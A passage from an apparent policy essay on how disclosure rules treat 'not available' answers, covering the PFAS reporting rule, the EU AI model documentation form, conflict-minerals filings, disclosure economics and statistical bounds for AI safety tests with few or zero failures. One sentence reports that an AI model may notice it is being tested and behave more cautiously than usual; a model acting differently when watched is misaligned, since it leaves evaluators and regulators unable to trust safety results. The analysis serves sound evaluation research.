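The 0.1% threshold makes sense because it excuses companies from searching for information their records would rarely contain. For most of the years in question, suppliers had no duty to tell importers about PFAS below that level.

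The exemption for imported articles is harder to defend on these grounds, because it also excuses the one in ten small importers that do know something. In 2023 EPA argued that such an exemption would perpetuate the gaps in its knowledge, and that it couldn't tell what importers knew without asking them. It now answers that the companies that make PFAS will still report which kinds of product their chemicals go into. That helps with goods that contain American-made PFAS, but not with a jacket that a foreign factory treated with foreign PFAS, because the importer is the only company in that chain that would have filed with EPA. The agency also argues that Congress meant the law to cover people who manufacture PFAS, not people who import things containing them. If that reading is right, the exemption is justified whatever importers know.

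As a compromise, EPA could keep the importers in the rule but limit the search they have to do. For example, it could let an importer check a few named documents for each product and then tick a box for "searched, not found". The database would then at least show which importers had searched.

The rule has been unsettled since 2023. Reporting was to begin in November 2024, but EPA postponed it to July 2025 and then to April 2026. EPA's *Modification to the Start of the Submission Period* (2026) set the current latest start date, January 31, 2027, because EPA needed time to answer comments on its proposal, including nearly 600 from individuals and more than 8,500 from mail-in campaigns. *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* (Borst, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic measure to bring the date forward, which Susan Collins of Maine was the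 only Republican to support.

As of November 2026, EPA had not yet sent its amendments to the White House budget office for review, according to the National Law Review. If EPA does nothing before January 31, reporting will open under the 2023 rule without any of the exemptions. Until companies start filing, nobody can say how often they will enter "not known", or whether having to search first makes them enter it less often.

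### The energy field in the EU's form for AI models

The EU's paperwork for AI developers allows the answer "not available" under certain conditions. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, including on energy use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that developers can sign to meet these duties. The chapter includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*.

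On this form, the developer enters the measured or estimated energy used to train the model, in megawatt-hours and to at least two significant figures. In a second box, it describes how it got the figure, ideally in about 100 words. If the developer doesn't know the energy use, it may estimate it from the computing resources it used. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also points out this option. The developer may enter "N/A" only if it can't make an estimate because a supplier of computing services or hardware hasn't provided critical information. It should then use the second box to disclose what type of information it lacks.

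A hypothetical example shows how narrow this exception is. A developer rents 2,000 AI chips from a cloud company for 60 days. Each chip, including its share of the server, draws about one kilowatt. Sixty days is 1,440 hours, so the chips use 2,000 × 1 × 1,440 = 2,880,000 kilowatt-hours, or 2,880 megawatt-hours. If cooling and losses in the data centre's wiring add 20%, the total is 3,456 megawatt-hours, and the developer enters 3.5 × 10³.

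Suppose the cloud company won't disclose how much cooling adds. The developer still doesn't need "N/A". It could assume that cooling adds between 10% and 60%, which gives a total of about 3,200 to 4,600 megawatt-hours, then enter a figure from the middle of that range and explain the assumption in the second box. "N/A" would be justified if the cloud company sold computing by the job and didn't disclose the number and type of its chips. The entry would read something like "N/A: the provider does not disclose how many chips it used, of what type, or their power draw." A regulator who got the same answer from several developers would know which cloud companies to approach.

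The form does not accept "not available" for the amount of computation. Every developer must give a measured or estimated figure and describe the method, much as every company under the PFAS rule must give its production volume. A developer that knows its computation and its type of chip can usually work out a rough energy figure, so requiring the computation figure also makes it harder to justify leaving the energy figure out.

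The energy field has weaknesses too. It requires two significant figures but no margin of error, so the developer in the example would have to enter something like "3.9 × 10³" when it knows only a range. Unlike Rule 409, the field doesn't require the developer to ask the supplier for the missing information and report the reply, or to give the part of the answer it has. A developer that never asked could therefore write the same explanation in the second box as one that asked three times.

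The letters "N/A" also have several meanings on the form. In the field for the hardware needed to use a model, they mean "not applicable", as when customers reach the model over the internet. In the field for maximum input size, they mean that the developer hasn't defined one. The energy field is the only one where they mean that somebody else has the information, and only the explanation in the second box makes this clear. If an official copied the form into a spreadsheet without that box, the reason would be lost.

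The public won't see these entries, because developers give the energy figures to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities, and only on request. Outsiders therefore can't count the blanks, although they could under the PFAS rule. Publicity might discourage developers from leaving blanks, but there is little of it here.

### Ten years of conflict minerals

Companies have not yet filed reports under the PFAS rule, and the entries on the EU's form are private. The best record of what companies do when a rule lets them answer "we don't know" comes from American rules on tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) profit from the trade in these conflict minerals. In 2010 Congress required companies whose products need these minerals to investigate whether theirs came from the DRC or a neighboring country, and the SEC adopted a detailed rule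 in 2012.

A company first makes what the SEC calls a reasonable country-of-origin inquiry, usually by sending questionnaires to its suppliers. If it then has reason to believe that its minerals may come from the region and aren't scrap, it must carry out due diligence, a fuller investigation of where they came from and who handled them. The SEC expected many companies to fail to determine this at first. For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, it let them describe their products as "DRC conflict undeterminable" and didn't require an independent audit of those products.

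The limit on this option never applied in practice. In April 2014, before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not force companies to declare that their products had "not been found" to be conflict-free. The SEC's staff then told companies that they didn't have to use any of the labels. Companies still had to describe their inquiries, but they could keep reporting that those inquiries had failed.

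The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has read samples of the filings to see what companies found. The figures below, from GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021), are the percentages of companies with each finding after the initial inquiry. They exclude the very few companies that relied on scrap.

| Filing year | Could not determine | May come from the region | Not from the region | No clear answer |
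|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67 | 4 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 2015 | 42 | 29 | 19 | 9 |
| 2016 | 41 | 25 | 24 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 32 | 21 | 13 |
| 2018 | 27 | 38 | 17 | 17 |
| 2019 | 36 | 35 | 14 | 14 |
| 2020 | 29 | 42 | 16 | 13 |

It is doubtful that companies learned as much after 2015 as the first column suggests, because more of them failed to give any clear answer over the same years. Together, the two groups without a usable answer made up 51% of companies in 2015 and 42% in 2020. GAO's estimates for 2020 have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, and GAO concluded that the results had not changed significantly since 2015. The one big improvement came between the first year and the second, when many companies moved from "could not determine" to "may come from the region".

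Due diligence often did not establish where a company's minerals came from. Among companies that carried it out, 67% could not confirm the source in their 2015 filings, according to GAO (2016), and about 97% could not determine whether the minerals had financed or benefited armed groups. The share unable to establish the source was 44% in 2020, 53% in 2022, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report for that year, and 62% in 2023, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024). GAO worded the finding slightly differently from year to year, and each sample was small, so the rise since 2020 may be partly noise. The figures do not show the steady decline one would hope for after a decade of practice.

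These companies generally tried to find the answer, but some of them really couldn't. In 2020, 78% of those that made an initial inquiry went on to due diligence, and 96% of filings mentioned a supplier survey. But a large company can have hundreds of suppliers, and many companies didn't hear back from all of them. Further up the supply chain, smugglers mix gold from different places, and once a smelter has melted it down, a questionnaire can't establish where it came from.

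The rule also gave companies little reason to find out whether their purchases had supported the conflict, because a company met its obligations by describing a decent search, whether or not the search succeeded. Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that companies faced no sanction for discovering that they had supported it. They faced none for failing to discover it either, and a company that expected bad news had its own reasons to stop at "could not determine". Readers can't tell from the filings which companies couldn't find out and which didn't try very hard, because both describe the same surveys and the same lack of response from suppliers.

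One clear benefit of the option was that GAO could count the failures. If the SEC had required a country of origin, many companies would probably have passed on whatever their suppliers told them, and Congress would have had a table of countries with no way of knowing how much of it was guesswork. Instead, Congress learned that most of the companies that investigated further in 2023 still couldn't trace their minerals. Industry stakeholders and experts also told GAO that the rule had pushed companies to track who handled their minerals. GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the DRC, although the SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods.

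The SEC's original time limit might have put more pressure on companies. After two years, those that still couldn't name a source would have lost the "undeterminable" label and the audit exemption, and would have had to choose between paying an auditor and finding better-documented suppliers. The court ruled before any company reached that point, so nobody found out how many could have traced their minerals if they'd had to.

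## What readers infer from a missing answer, and how the rule affects testing

Many companies that filed conflict-minerals reports gave no usable answer, and readers had to guess why. Economists have studied what readers should conclude, which depends largely on whether they think the company knew the answer. They have also studied how disclosure rules affect what companies try to find out, since a company that must publish whatever it learns may prefer to learn less.

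### Why a company might publish bad news voluntarily

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that under certain conditions, keeping quiet doesn't help a seller who knows that a product is poor. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year. Grossman's example is a closed box that could hold anything from no apples to 100. The seller knows how many are inside, the buyers know that he knows, and anyone can count the apples after the sale, so a false label would get him into trouble. He may still leave the label off, or write something true but vague.

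Suppose a seller labels a box "at least six apples". If there were seven, the seller would have written "at least seven" and charged more, so the box must hold exactly six. A box with no label must be empty, because even a seller with three apples would have mentioned them.

*Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, presents the same argument in rounds. The argument applies easily to safety, for example in a market where many companies sell products with safety scores spread evenly from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (harmless). Each company knows its score and can prove it, and buyers pay more for a safer product.

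1. At first nobody publishes a score, so buyers assume that every product is average, at 0.5.
2. Companies with scores above 0.5 are getting less than their products are worth, so they publish.
3. The companies still silent all have scores between 0 and 0.5. Buyers lower their estimate for silent companies to 0.25.
4. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing. They do so, and the estimate for the rest falls to 0.125.
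5. This continues until only the very worst company has nothing to gain, and its silence gives it away.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it always happened, a law against lying would be enough, and nobody would need a law requiring disclosure. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The company knows the answer, and readers know that it does.
- Somebody can check a published answer, so that lying doesn't pay.
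- Publishing costs next to nothing.
- Readers agree on which answers are better.
- Readers are suspicious enough to assume the worst about a company that gives no answer.

The hypothetical plant that leaked 800 pounds of solvent fails the first two conditions. It never measured its leaks, and nobody can check the figure now because the gas has dispersed. AI developers may fail the next two as well. Publishing the details of a weapons test might help an attacker. A high score on a virology exam could alarm a regulator but attract a drug company, so it isn't obvious whether a silent developer would be hiding a high score or a low one.

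### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can easily verify, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". In his model, buyers treat a claim that the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is free to make and nobody can check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still convey information if the two sides want nearly the same thing. Suppose a product's safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the company wants readers to believe the score is 0.1 higher than it is. Readers can't trust an exact figure, because the company would inflate it. But they can believe the company if it says only whether the score is below or above 0.3, and they then assume the middle of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65.

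A company with a true score of 0.3 wants readers to believe 0.4. Readers will guess either 0.15 or 0.65, depending on which statement it makes, and both guesses are 0.25 away from 0.4, so the company has no preference between the statements. With a lower score it prefers "below", because 0.65 is further from what it wants readers to believe, and with a higher score it prefers "above". Both statements are therefore honest, though crude. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, readers could no longer rely on even these two statements. A company that always wants to look as safe as possible can't convey anything, because it would make the most reassuring statement whatever its true score.

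An unexplained "low risk" in a model report is close to cheap talk, though not purely that, since a developer may face penalties for a false statement and its staff may contradict it. But those restraints are weak when no later evidence will clearly refute the judgement. Explaining how the judgement was derived makes the report less like cheap talk, because an outsider can check parts of the derivation.

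Grossman also considered a seller who can't prove quality but can promise to pay if the product breaks. Buyers then become suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full warranty. This works for cars but much less well for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns, making a promise to cover all of it worth little.

### When the company may really not know

In 1985 Ronald Dye published what became the standard model of a company that may have no information to disclose. Golding had analyzed a very similar case three years earlier, in which every firm tests its product but some tests are inconclusive. A firm with an inconclusive result labels its product "quality unknown". A firm with a bad result can use the same label, and Golding thought it would rarely get caught, because it can always claim that it never ran the test.

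Take the safety scores from 0 to 1 again, but suppose that each company knows its score only with probability *p*. Readers know *p* but can't tell which companies are informed. An informed company publishes if its score is higher than the score readers assume for silent companies. Call that assumed score *x*. There are then two kinds of silent company:

- Uninformed companies make up a share 1 − *p* of all companies, and their average score is 0.5.
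- Informed companies with scores below *x* make up a share *p* × *x*, and their average score is *x*/2.

Readers are right on average only if *x* equals the average score of everyone who is silent:

*x* = [*p*·*x*·(*x*/2) + (1 − *p*)·(1/2)] / [*p*·*x* + (1 − *p*)]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting terms gives

*p*·*x*²/2 + (1 − *p*)·*x* = (1 − *p*)/2

If half the companies are informed, this becomes *x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0, and *x* is about 0.41. Informed companies hide any score below that and publish the rest. The table gives the result for 1,000 companies at different values of *p*.

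| Chance that a company is informed | Threshold *x* | Silent because they don't know | Silent because they are hiding a low score | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 500 | 207 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 100 | 216 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

As more companies learn their scores, fewer stay silent, and readers become more suspicious of those that do. A company with a bad score can hide only among companies that really don't know theirs. When the number of uninformed companies falls from 500 to 100, readers think worse of silence, so companies with middling scores do better by publishing. The companies still withholding scores have worse ones than before, and far fewer uninformed companies are silent alongside them. If every company knows its score, readers can no longer attribute silence to ignorance, and the result is Grossman's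 complete unravelling.

Between the first two rows, the number of companies hiding a score rises by only nine, because more companies have a score to hide but a smaller fraction of them want to hide it. A regulator who saw the number of blanks fall from 707 to 316 might mistakenly conclude that companies had become more honest.

Golding pointed out that readers don't have to know *p* at the start, because they can learn it by counting the "quality unknown" labels. If scores are evenly spread, the share of silent companies that are hiding a low score equals the share of all companies that publish. For example, if 40% of companies publish, then 40% of the silent ones are hiding a low score. Real scores won't be spread so evenly, and the shortcut also assumes that readers penalize silence. It would be a mistake to apply it to the conflict-minerals filings, since there is little sign that customers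 or investors punished companies for answering "could not determine".

The model suggests that readers should interpret a blank differently depending on which line of a model report it appears on. A large developer has very probably run an automated biology exam, so a missing score should worry readers. Many developers won't have run a trial with novices, so a missing result there reveals much less. Requiring companies to search their records before answering "not available" raises the chance that a company knows the result, which changes what readers should infer from a blank. If companies must also explain the blank, readers may be able to distinguish some of the companies that don't know the result from those that are hiding it.

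### How people read silence and vagueness in experiments

Outside the laboratory, companies often stay silent when theory predicts they should disclose. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) cites earlier work showing that makers of salad dressing didn't volunteer high fat content and that film studios didn't screen bad films for critics in advance. One possible reason is that readers aren't suspicious enough of silence.

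In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender has private information and chooses whether to reveal it, and a receiver responds to the message or to its absence. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and they were right, on average, about how receivers would react. Many receivers were too trusting about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes.

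Deversi and colleagues added vague answers to that design. They ran eight sessions in Munich with 158 people, each of whom played 15 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a random partner each time. Each round, the sender saw a number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and could send a message about it before the receiver guessed it. Senders earned more for a high guess and receivers for an accurate one. In the "precise" version, played by 78 people, the sender could reveal the exact number or stay silent. In the "flexible" version, played by 80, the sender could also give any range that contained the number.

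In the precise version, senders almost never revealed a 0 or a 1. They revealed a 2 about 40% of the time and higher numbers more than 80% of the time. The numbers they withheld averaged about 1.25, but receivers who got no message guessed about 1.65. So receivers treated silence as bad news, but underestimated how bad it was.

Senders in the flexible version used the extra freedom skilfully. Those with a 3 most often sent the true statement "3 to 5", and those with a 4 sent "4 to 5", which was also true. A receiver who thinks about the sender's motives will assume the bottom of the range, because a sender with a better number would have started the range higher. A naive receiver assumes the middle, and so guesses 4 instead of 3 after seeing "3 to 5". Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated because they made the naive guess in fewer than 15% of the rounds in which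 the sender hadn't given an exact number. They classed the other 43% as naive.

Banning vague messages reduced how often senders revealed something from 75% to 51.5%. It still helped the naive receivers, whose guesses came about 0.25 closer to the true number on average. For all receivers together, the improvement was only 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. It rose to 0.16 and became statistically significant when the researchers counted only the roughly 70% of exchanges in which the sender had played as the theory predicts. They argued that companies behave more like those senders, which is plausible for a firm with a legal department. But the case for precise answers then rests partly on leaving out the senders who made mistakes.

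Receivers in both versions became more suspicious with practice but were still too trusting in the last five rounds. They learned the true number after every round, whereas someone who reads "low risk" in a model report may never find out whether it was true. Deversi and colleagues also mention older experiments in which senders eventually disclosed everything after enough repetition, but those experiments had several receivers bidding in auctions, which may have produced the result in some other way.

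Naive readers make hiding more attractive. Suppose 90% of companies are informed, as in the second row of the table, but 43% of readers assume that a silent company is average. A company that cares about the average reader's opinion will then hide any score below about 0.36, instead of 0.24. Out of 1,000 companies, about 325 would hide a low score, compared with 216 when all readers are suspicious.

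Some of EPA's public tools build in the naive reading when they display 250 for the Form R range from 11 to 499 pounds. A factory that released 450 pounds has more reason to use that range than one that released 20. (Many probably use it only because it is easier.)

The senders in Munich always knew their number, so a ban on ranges could only remove spin. But a company that reports an estimate may use a range because it is unsure. Deversi and colleagues acknowledge that forcing such a company to be precise would make readers too confident. The EU's energy field carries that risk because it has no margin of error. A better rule would require both a best estimate and a range, with the reasons for each, so that the company can't leave readers to pick a flattering number.

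### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company can often choose whether to test its product, and having to publish the result can discourage it from testing. Suppose a developer is considering a $2 million safety test with two equally likely results. Publishing a good result would raise its sales by $10 million, and publishing a bad one would cut them by $10 million. If disclosure is voluntary and readers can't tell who has tested, the developer can withhold a bad result. If we ignore any suspicion its silence might arouse, the test raises sales by $5 million on average, so the developer runs it. If it must publish either result, the possible gain and loss cancel out, so it doesn't spend the $2 million on testing.

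The duty also changes how readers interpret silence. If companies have to publish whatever they know, and the law works, a company that publishes nothing must know nothing, so readers assume that its product is average. In the model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1985), a seller fails to test and disclose *only* if disclosure is mandatory, a result the paper calls paradoxical. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller who could easily have tested can't prove that it didn't. Buyers suspect that it is hiding bad results, so it has to test and publish to dispel the suspicion.

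Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied the more realistic case in which testing costs money, and costs some firms more than others. They found the same two effects under voluntary disclosure. A firm that tests does better because it can hide bad results, and a firm that doesn't test does worse because buyers suspect it of hiding them. Both effects lead more firms to test.

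Polinsky and Shavell showed that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers see every bad result, and they don't unfairly suspect firms that know nothing. Under voluntary disclosure, more firms test, and some discover that their products are safer than buyers thought. When they publish these results, people buy products they would wrongly have avoided. Voluntary disclosure is better overall if that benefit is large enough and the extra tests are cheap enough.

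This argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. In the model, the extra tests benefit buyers only when the results are good, because firms suppress bad results. A regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe mainly needs the bad results. But the model leaves out the possibility that a firm finds a hazard and fixes it without disclosing it. If developers often do that, undisclosed tests are worth more than Polinsky and Shavell's calculation implies.

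Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had earlier reached a conclusion more favourable to disclosure duties. In that analysis, voluntary disclosure led people to spend too much on acquiring information, and mandatory disclosure was socially desirable for sellers. Buyers, however, might have no reason to look for useful information if they had to disclose it. An oil company, for instance, might not survey a farmer's land if it had to reveal what it found before making an offer.

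That favourable result for sellers depends on what they know at the outset. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, mandatory disclosure produces the best outcome if buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not if the seller already knows more before investigating. AI developers already know more than buyers before they test, and a developer that expects a bad result has an especially good reason not to test.

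Tougher enforcement doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a regulator that can detect and fine firms that hold back results. In the model, stricter enforcement reduced selective reporting but also reduced research into product quality, and the best policy didn't necessarily eliminate selective reporting.

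These theoretical results give the direction of the effect under stated assumptions, but its size could be small for a developer whose customers or insurers insist on tests anyway. The effect also depends on liability. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes gains nothing by hiding risks from its customers, because they expect full compensation, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. But this requires a firm that can pay, and a company facing a catastrophe would run into the same limit as with a warranty.

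### Adding a duty to test

The obvious reply is to require companies to test as well as disclose, so that they can't avoid bad news by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could perfectly control how much firms find out, it should also make them disclose it, and the disclosure duty would no longer discourage testing. So it matters a great deal whether an AI law requires developers to run tests or only to report the ones they choose to run.

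A duty to test can also move an industry out of a stable situation in which no firm tests. Golding studied voluntary disclosure where each firm decides whether to pay for a fully reliable test. Scores run from 0 to 1, and prices and costs are measured on the same scale, so the best product sells for 1 more than the worst. If no other firm tests, buyers assume that a silent firm's product is average. A firm that tests then has a 50% chance of scoring above 0.5, which would raise its price by 0.25 on average, so the test is worth 0.125 to it. If every other firm tests, buyers assume that a silent firm has the worst possible product, and the test is worth 0.5. If the test costs between 0.125 and 0.5, an industry in which every firm tests is stable, and so is one in which no firm does.

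Golding did not conclude that everyone should test. If firms can't change the quality of their products and buyers don't mind risk, a test only moves money from one firm to another. Compulsory testing is easier to justify when it gives firms a reason to improve their products. In Golding's example, where a quarter of tests are inconclusive, requiring a test that costs about 0.20 leaves society better off by roughly 0.03 per product, because firms switch to a better production process. If the test costs 0.25, society is slightly worse off. These figures leave out harm to third parties. Preventing that harm would be the main reason to test whether an AI model can help with weapons, so the figures probably understate the value of such a test.

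Specifying the test is a harder problem. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and didn't have to test how long the brake cables would last. Mattress makers had to expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes but didn't have to test for longer or find out whether the smoke was toxic. In both cases a company could comply fully and still avoid learning something customers would want to know.

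A regulator could require a developer to test whether its AI model can help with biological weapons, but let the developer decide how hard testers should try to draw out the model's abilities. A developer that prefers not to know could give its testers two days and the model an easy exam. Companies that choose their own tests may also choose ones that reveal little. *Test Design* found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers decide what information to provide, and that a public authority could improve matters by making the tests harder to pass.

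Requiring the most precise test available isn't always best either. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a profit-seeking certifier leaves some sellers uninformed, as in Dye's model, and sellers disclose only part of what they know. A regulator who wants as much transparency as possible prefers a less precise test, because more sellers take it and publish the result. For AI models, a moderately good test that every developer runs might therefore be better than an excellent one that only two or three can afford.

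If a regulator can't specify a good test, it can still require each developer to state which tests it ran and whether it is withholding any results. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that a private auditor couldn't certify a firm's ignorance, because the auditor couldn't discover everything the firm knows. Governments, however, can demand documents and question staff under oath. A developer's false claim that it never ran a test is much easier to investigate than its judgement that its model is low risk, because running a test leaves emails, invoices and computer logs.

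## What few tests can support, and what to assume when there are none

Suppose a developer can prove that it ran a test in which testers made 20 attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and none succeeded. A model that gives dangerous help once in every 20 attempts on average would still produce this result about 36% of the time, so the result doesn't justify reporting the risk as zero.

### The bound after zero failures

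A clean record can't show that the risk is zero, but it can rule out high risks. Call the chance of a bad outcome in a single trial *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no bad outcome in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

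*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound. For all but the smallest tests it is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three.

| Trials without a bad outcome | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If 12 novices all fail at a laboratory task with a model's help, the trial can't rule out a success rate of 22% at 95% confidence. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that the true rate is below 22%, which would also depend on what one believed before the test.

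Doctors have used such bounds for decades to describe complications they haven't yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Some AI researchers now report results the same way. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation method wrongly admitted none of 20 components. The paper gives 13.91% as the upper limit on the false-positive rate, which passes only because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand. It warns against reading the result as "no false positives".

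A regulator can also set a limit on the rate of bad outcomes and calculate how many clean trials to require. The formula, which appears in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), is log(0.05) divided by log(1 − limit), rounded up. A limit of 1% requires 299 clean trials, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. Good products can also fail under this rule. A product with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would complete 299 trials without a bad outcome only 22% of the time. A regulator could allow a few bad outcomes in a larger test, but that costs more.

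### What the formula assumes

The formula applies to independent trials that all have the same chance of a bad outcome. Thirty attempts at each of 10 questions make 300 attempts, but they aren't 300 independent trials. If the model lacks a fact that one question requires, it will probably fail that question all 30 times. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about those 10 questions but much less about the thousands that an attacker might ask.

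Developers' published zeros often don't fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one early zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google's counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in a number of attempts that varied from 5 to 30. A reader can't put any of these counts straight into the formula. A bare "0%" is even less useful, since it doesn't give the number of trials and may be a small positive figure rounded down. (The paper took only one result per developer, so it doesn't show how common these practices are.)

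The developer must also report every trial. If it runs five batches of 20 and publishes only the clean one, the bound is invalid. The grader must be able to recognise a bad outcome. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the scoring rule defines the event, so a stricter grader that flags borderline answers measures a different, higher rate. That can help, because more frequent events are easier to detect. The paper also proves that, for any given scoring rule, a clean result isn't informative evidence of safety if the harm is rare enough compared with the number of trials evaluators can run, however varied the prompts.

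### Why more trials don't fix a proxy test

Even if the trials meet all these conditions, the bound applies only to the proxy test, not to a real attack. Suppose novices succeed in a simulation four percentage points less often than real attackers would in earnest, because attackers have months to practise and novices have a week. (The four points are invented. In practice nobody knows the gap.)

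| Clean trials of the proxy | Upper bound on the proxy | Upper bound on the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 17.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4.01% |

Increasing the number of trials from 20 to 300 is well worth the money, but going on to 30,000 costs 100 times as much and removes only one percentage point of uncertainty. The remaining four points come from the difference between the simulation and a real attack. To reduce those, the developer needs a more realistic test or better evidence of how the simulation relates to reality.

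A researcher can also measure the wrong thing. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* measured the size of a fault as the share of a component's definition that had changed, then found that a different measure predicted the results better. More trials would not have corrected the original measure. An AI model may also notice that it is being tested and behave more cautiously than usual. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, combining several kinds of test then helps less than expected, because they all record the same cautious behaviour.

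A model report that gives a bound should therefore state separately how far the proxy might differ from the real outcome. That estimate is a judgement, so if the developer merges it with the bound into one figure, readers may think the whole figure came from a statistical formula.

### Loans that have almost never defaulted

Banks face a similar problem with their safest borrowers. A bank sorts borrowers into grades and estimates each grade's probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a year. Some grades go for years without a default. If the bank relied on that record alone, it would get a probability of zero and would seem to need no protection against losses on those loans.

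Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the upper bound as the estimate and combining it with the bank's ranking of its borrowers. Both worked at Germany's central bank. In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, the safest, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, the riskiest. None of them defaulted last year. At 95% confidence the method works like this:

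1. Nothing limits how risky grade C might be except its own record. With 300 borrowers and no defaults, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%.
2. Grade B is no riskier than C, if the ranking is right. The most cautious assumption that fits the ranking is that the two are equally risky, so the bank pools their 700 borrowers and gets 0.43%.
3. By the same reasoning, the bank assumes that grade A is as risky as B and C. It pools all 800 borrowers and gets 0.37%.

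The ranking matters a lot here. If the bank used only the 100 borrowers in grade A, the bound for that grade would be 2.95%, three times the bound for grade C, even though the bank trusts grade A borrowers most.

The choice of confidence level matters just as much. Pluto and Tasche calculated the estimates at six levels, all from the same record of 800 borrowers and no defaults:

| Confidence level | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C |
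|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 75% | 0.17% | 0.20% | 0.46% |
| 90% | 0.29% | 0.33% | 0.76% |
| 95% | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 0.57% | 0.66% | 1.52% |
| 99.9% | 0.86% | 0.98% | 2.28% |

The estimates at the 99.9% level are about ten times those at the 50% level. If the bank has lent €1 billion to grade C, it would expect €2.3 million of those loans to default each year using the 50% estimate and €22.8 million using the 99.9% estimate. The right level can't be determined from the data, because it depends on how much caution the bank or its regulator wants. Pluto and Tasche remarked only that levels below 95% seemed more suitable. A company that is free to choose the level, and doesn't have to disclose it, can therefore get almost any estimate it likes within that range.

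Defaults also tend to cluster, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. A year without defaults may just reflect a good economy, so 300 surviving borrowers are weaker evidence than 300 independent trials. When Pluto and Tasche allowed for this, using the lowest correlation in the rules for corporate loans at the time, the 95% bound for grade C rose from 0.99% to 2.78%, and the 99.9% bound rose from 2.28% to 9.84%. With five years of data and no defaults, the 95% bound for grade C fell to 0.37%, even with the correlation included.

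Some bankers found the method too cautious. If two borrowers in grade B and one in grade C default, the average default rate across all 800 is 0.375%. Yet the method gives grade A, where nobody defaulted, 0.46% even at the 50% confidence level and without correlation. Pluto and Tasche considered scaling the estimates down to match the average, but noted that this removes all the caution, and preferred scaling them to an upper bound for the whole portfolio. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) reports that practitioners seemed to use the original method widely despite the criticism. It offers an alternative that requires no confidence level and gives results similar to bounds at 50% to 75% when defaults are only weakly correlated. A Bayesian method still requires judgement, though, because it starts from an assumption about which default rates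 were plausible before the data came in.

An AI developer could borrow evidence in the same way. If it is sure that its small model is no more dangerous than its large one, 300 clean trials of the large model also count towards the small one. But the newest and most capable model, which is usually the one people worry about most, is in the same position as grade C. Trials of its weaker predecessors don't count towards it, so its bound has to rest on its own trials.

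### When regulators stopped accepting banks' own figures

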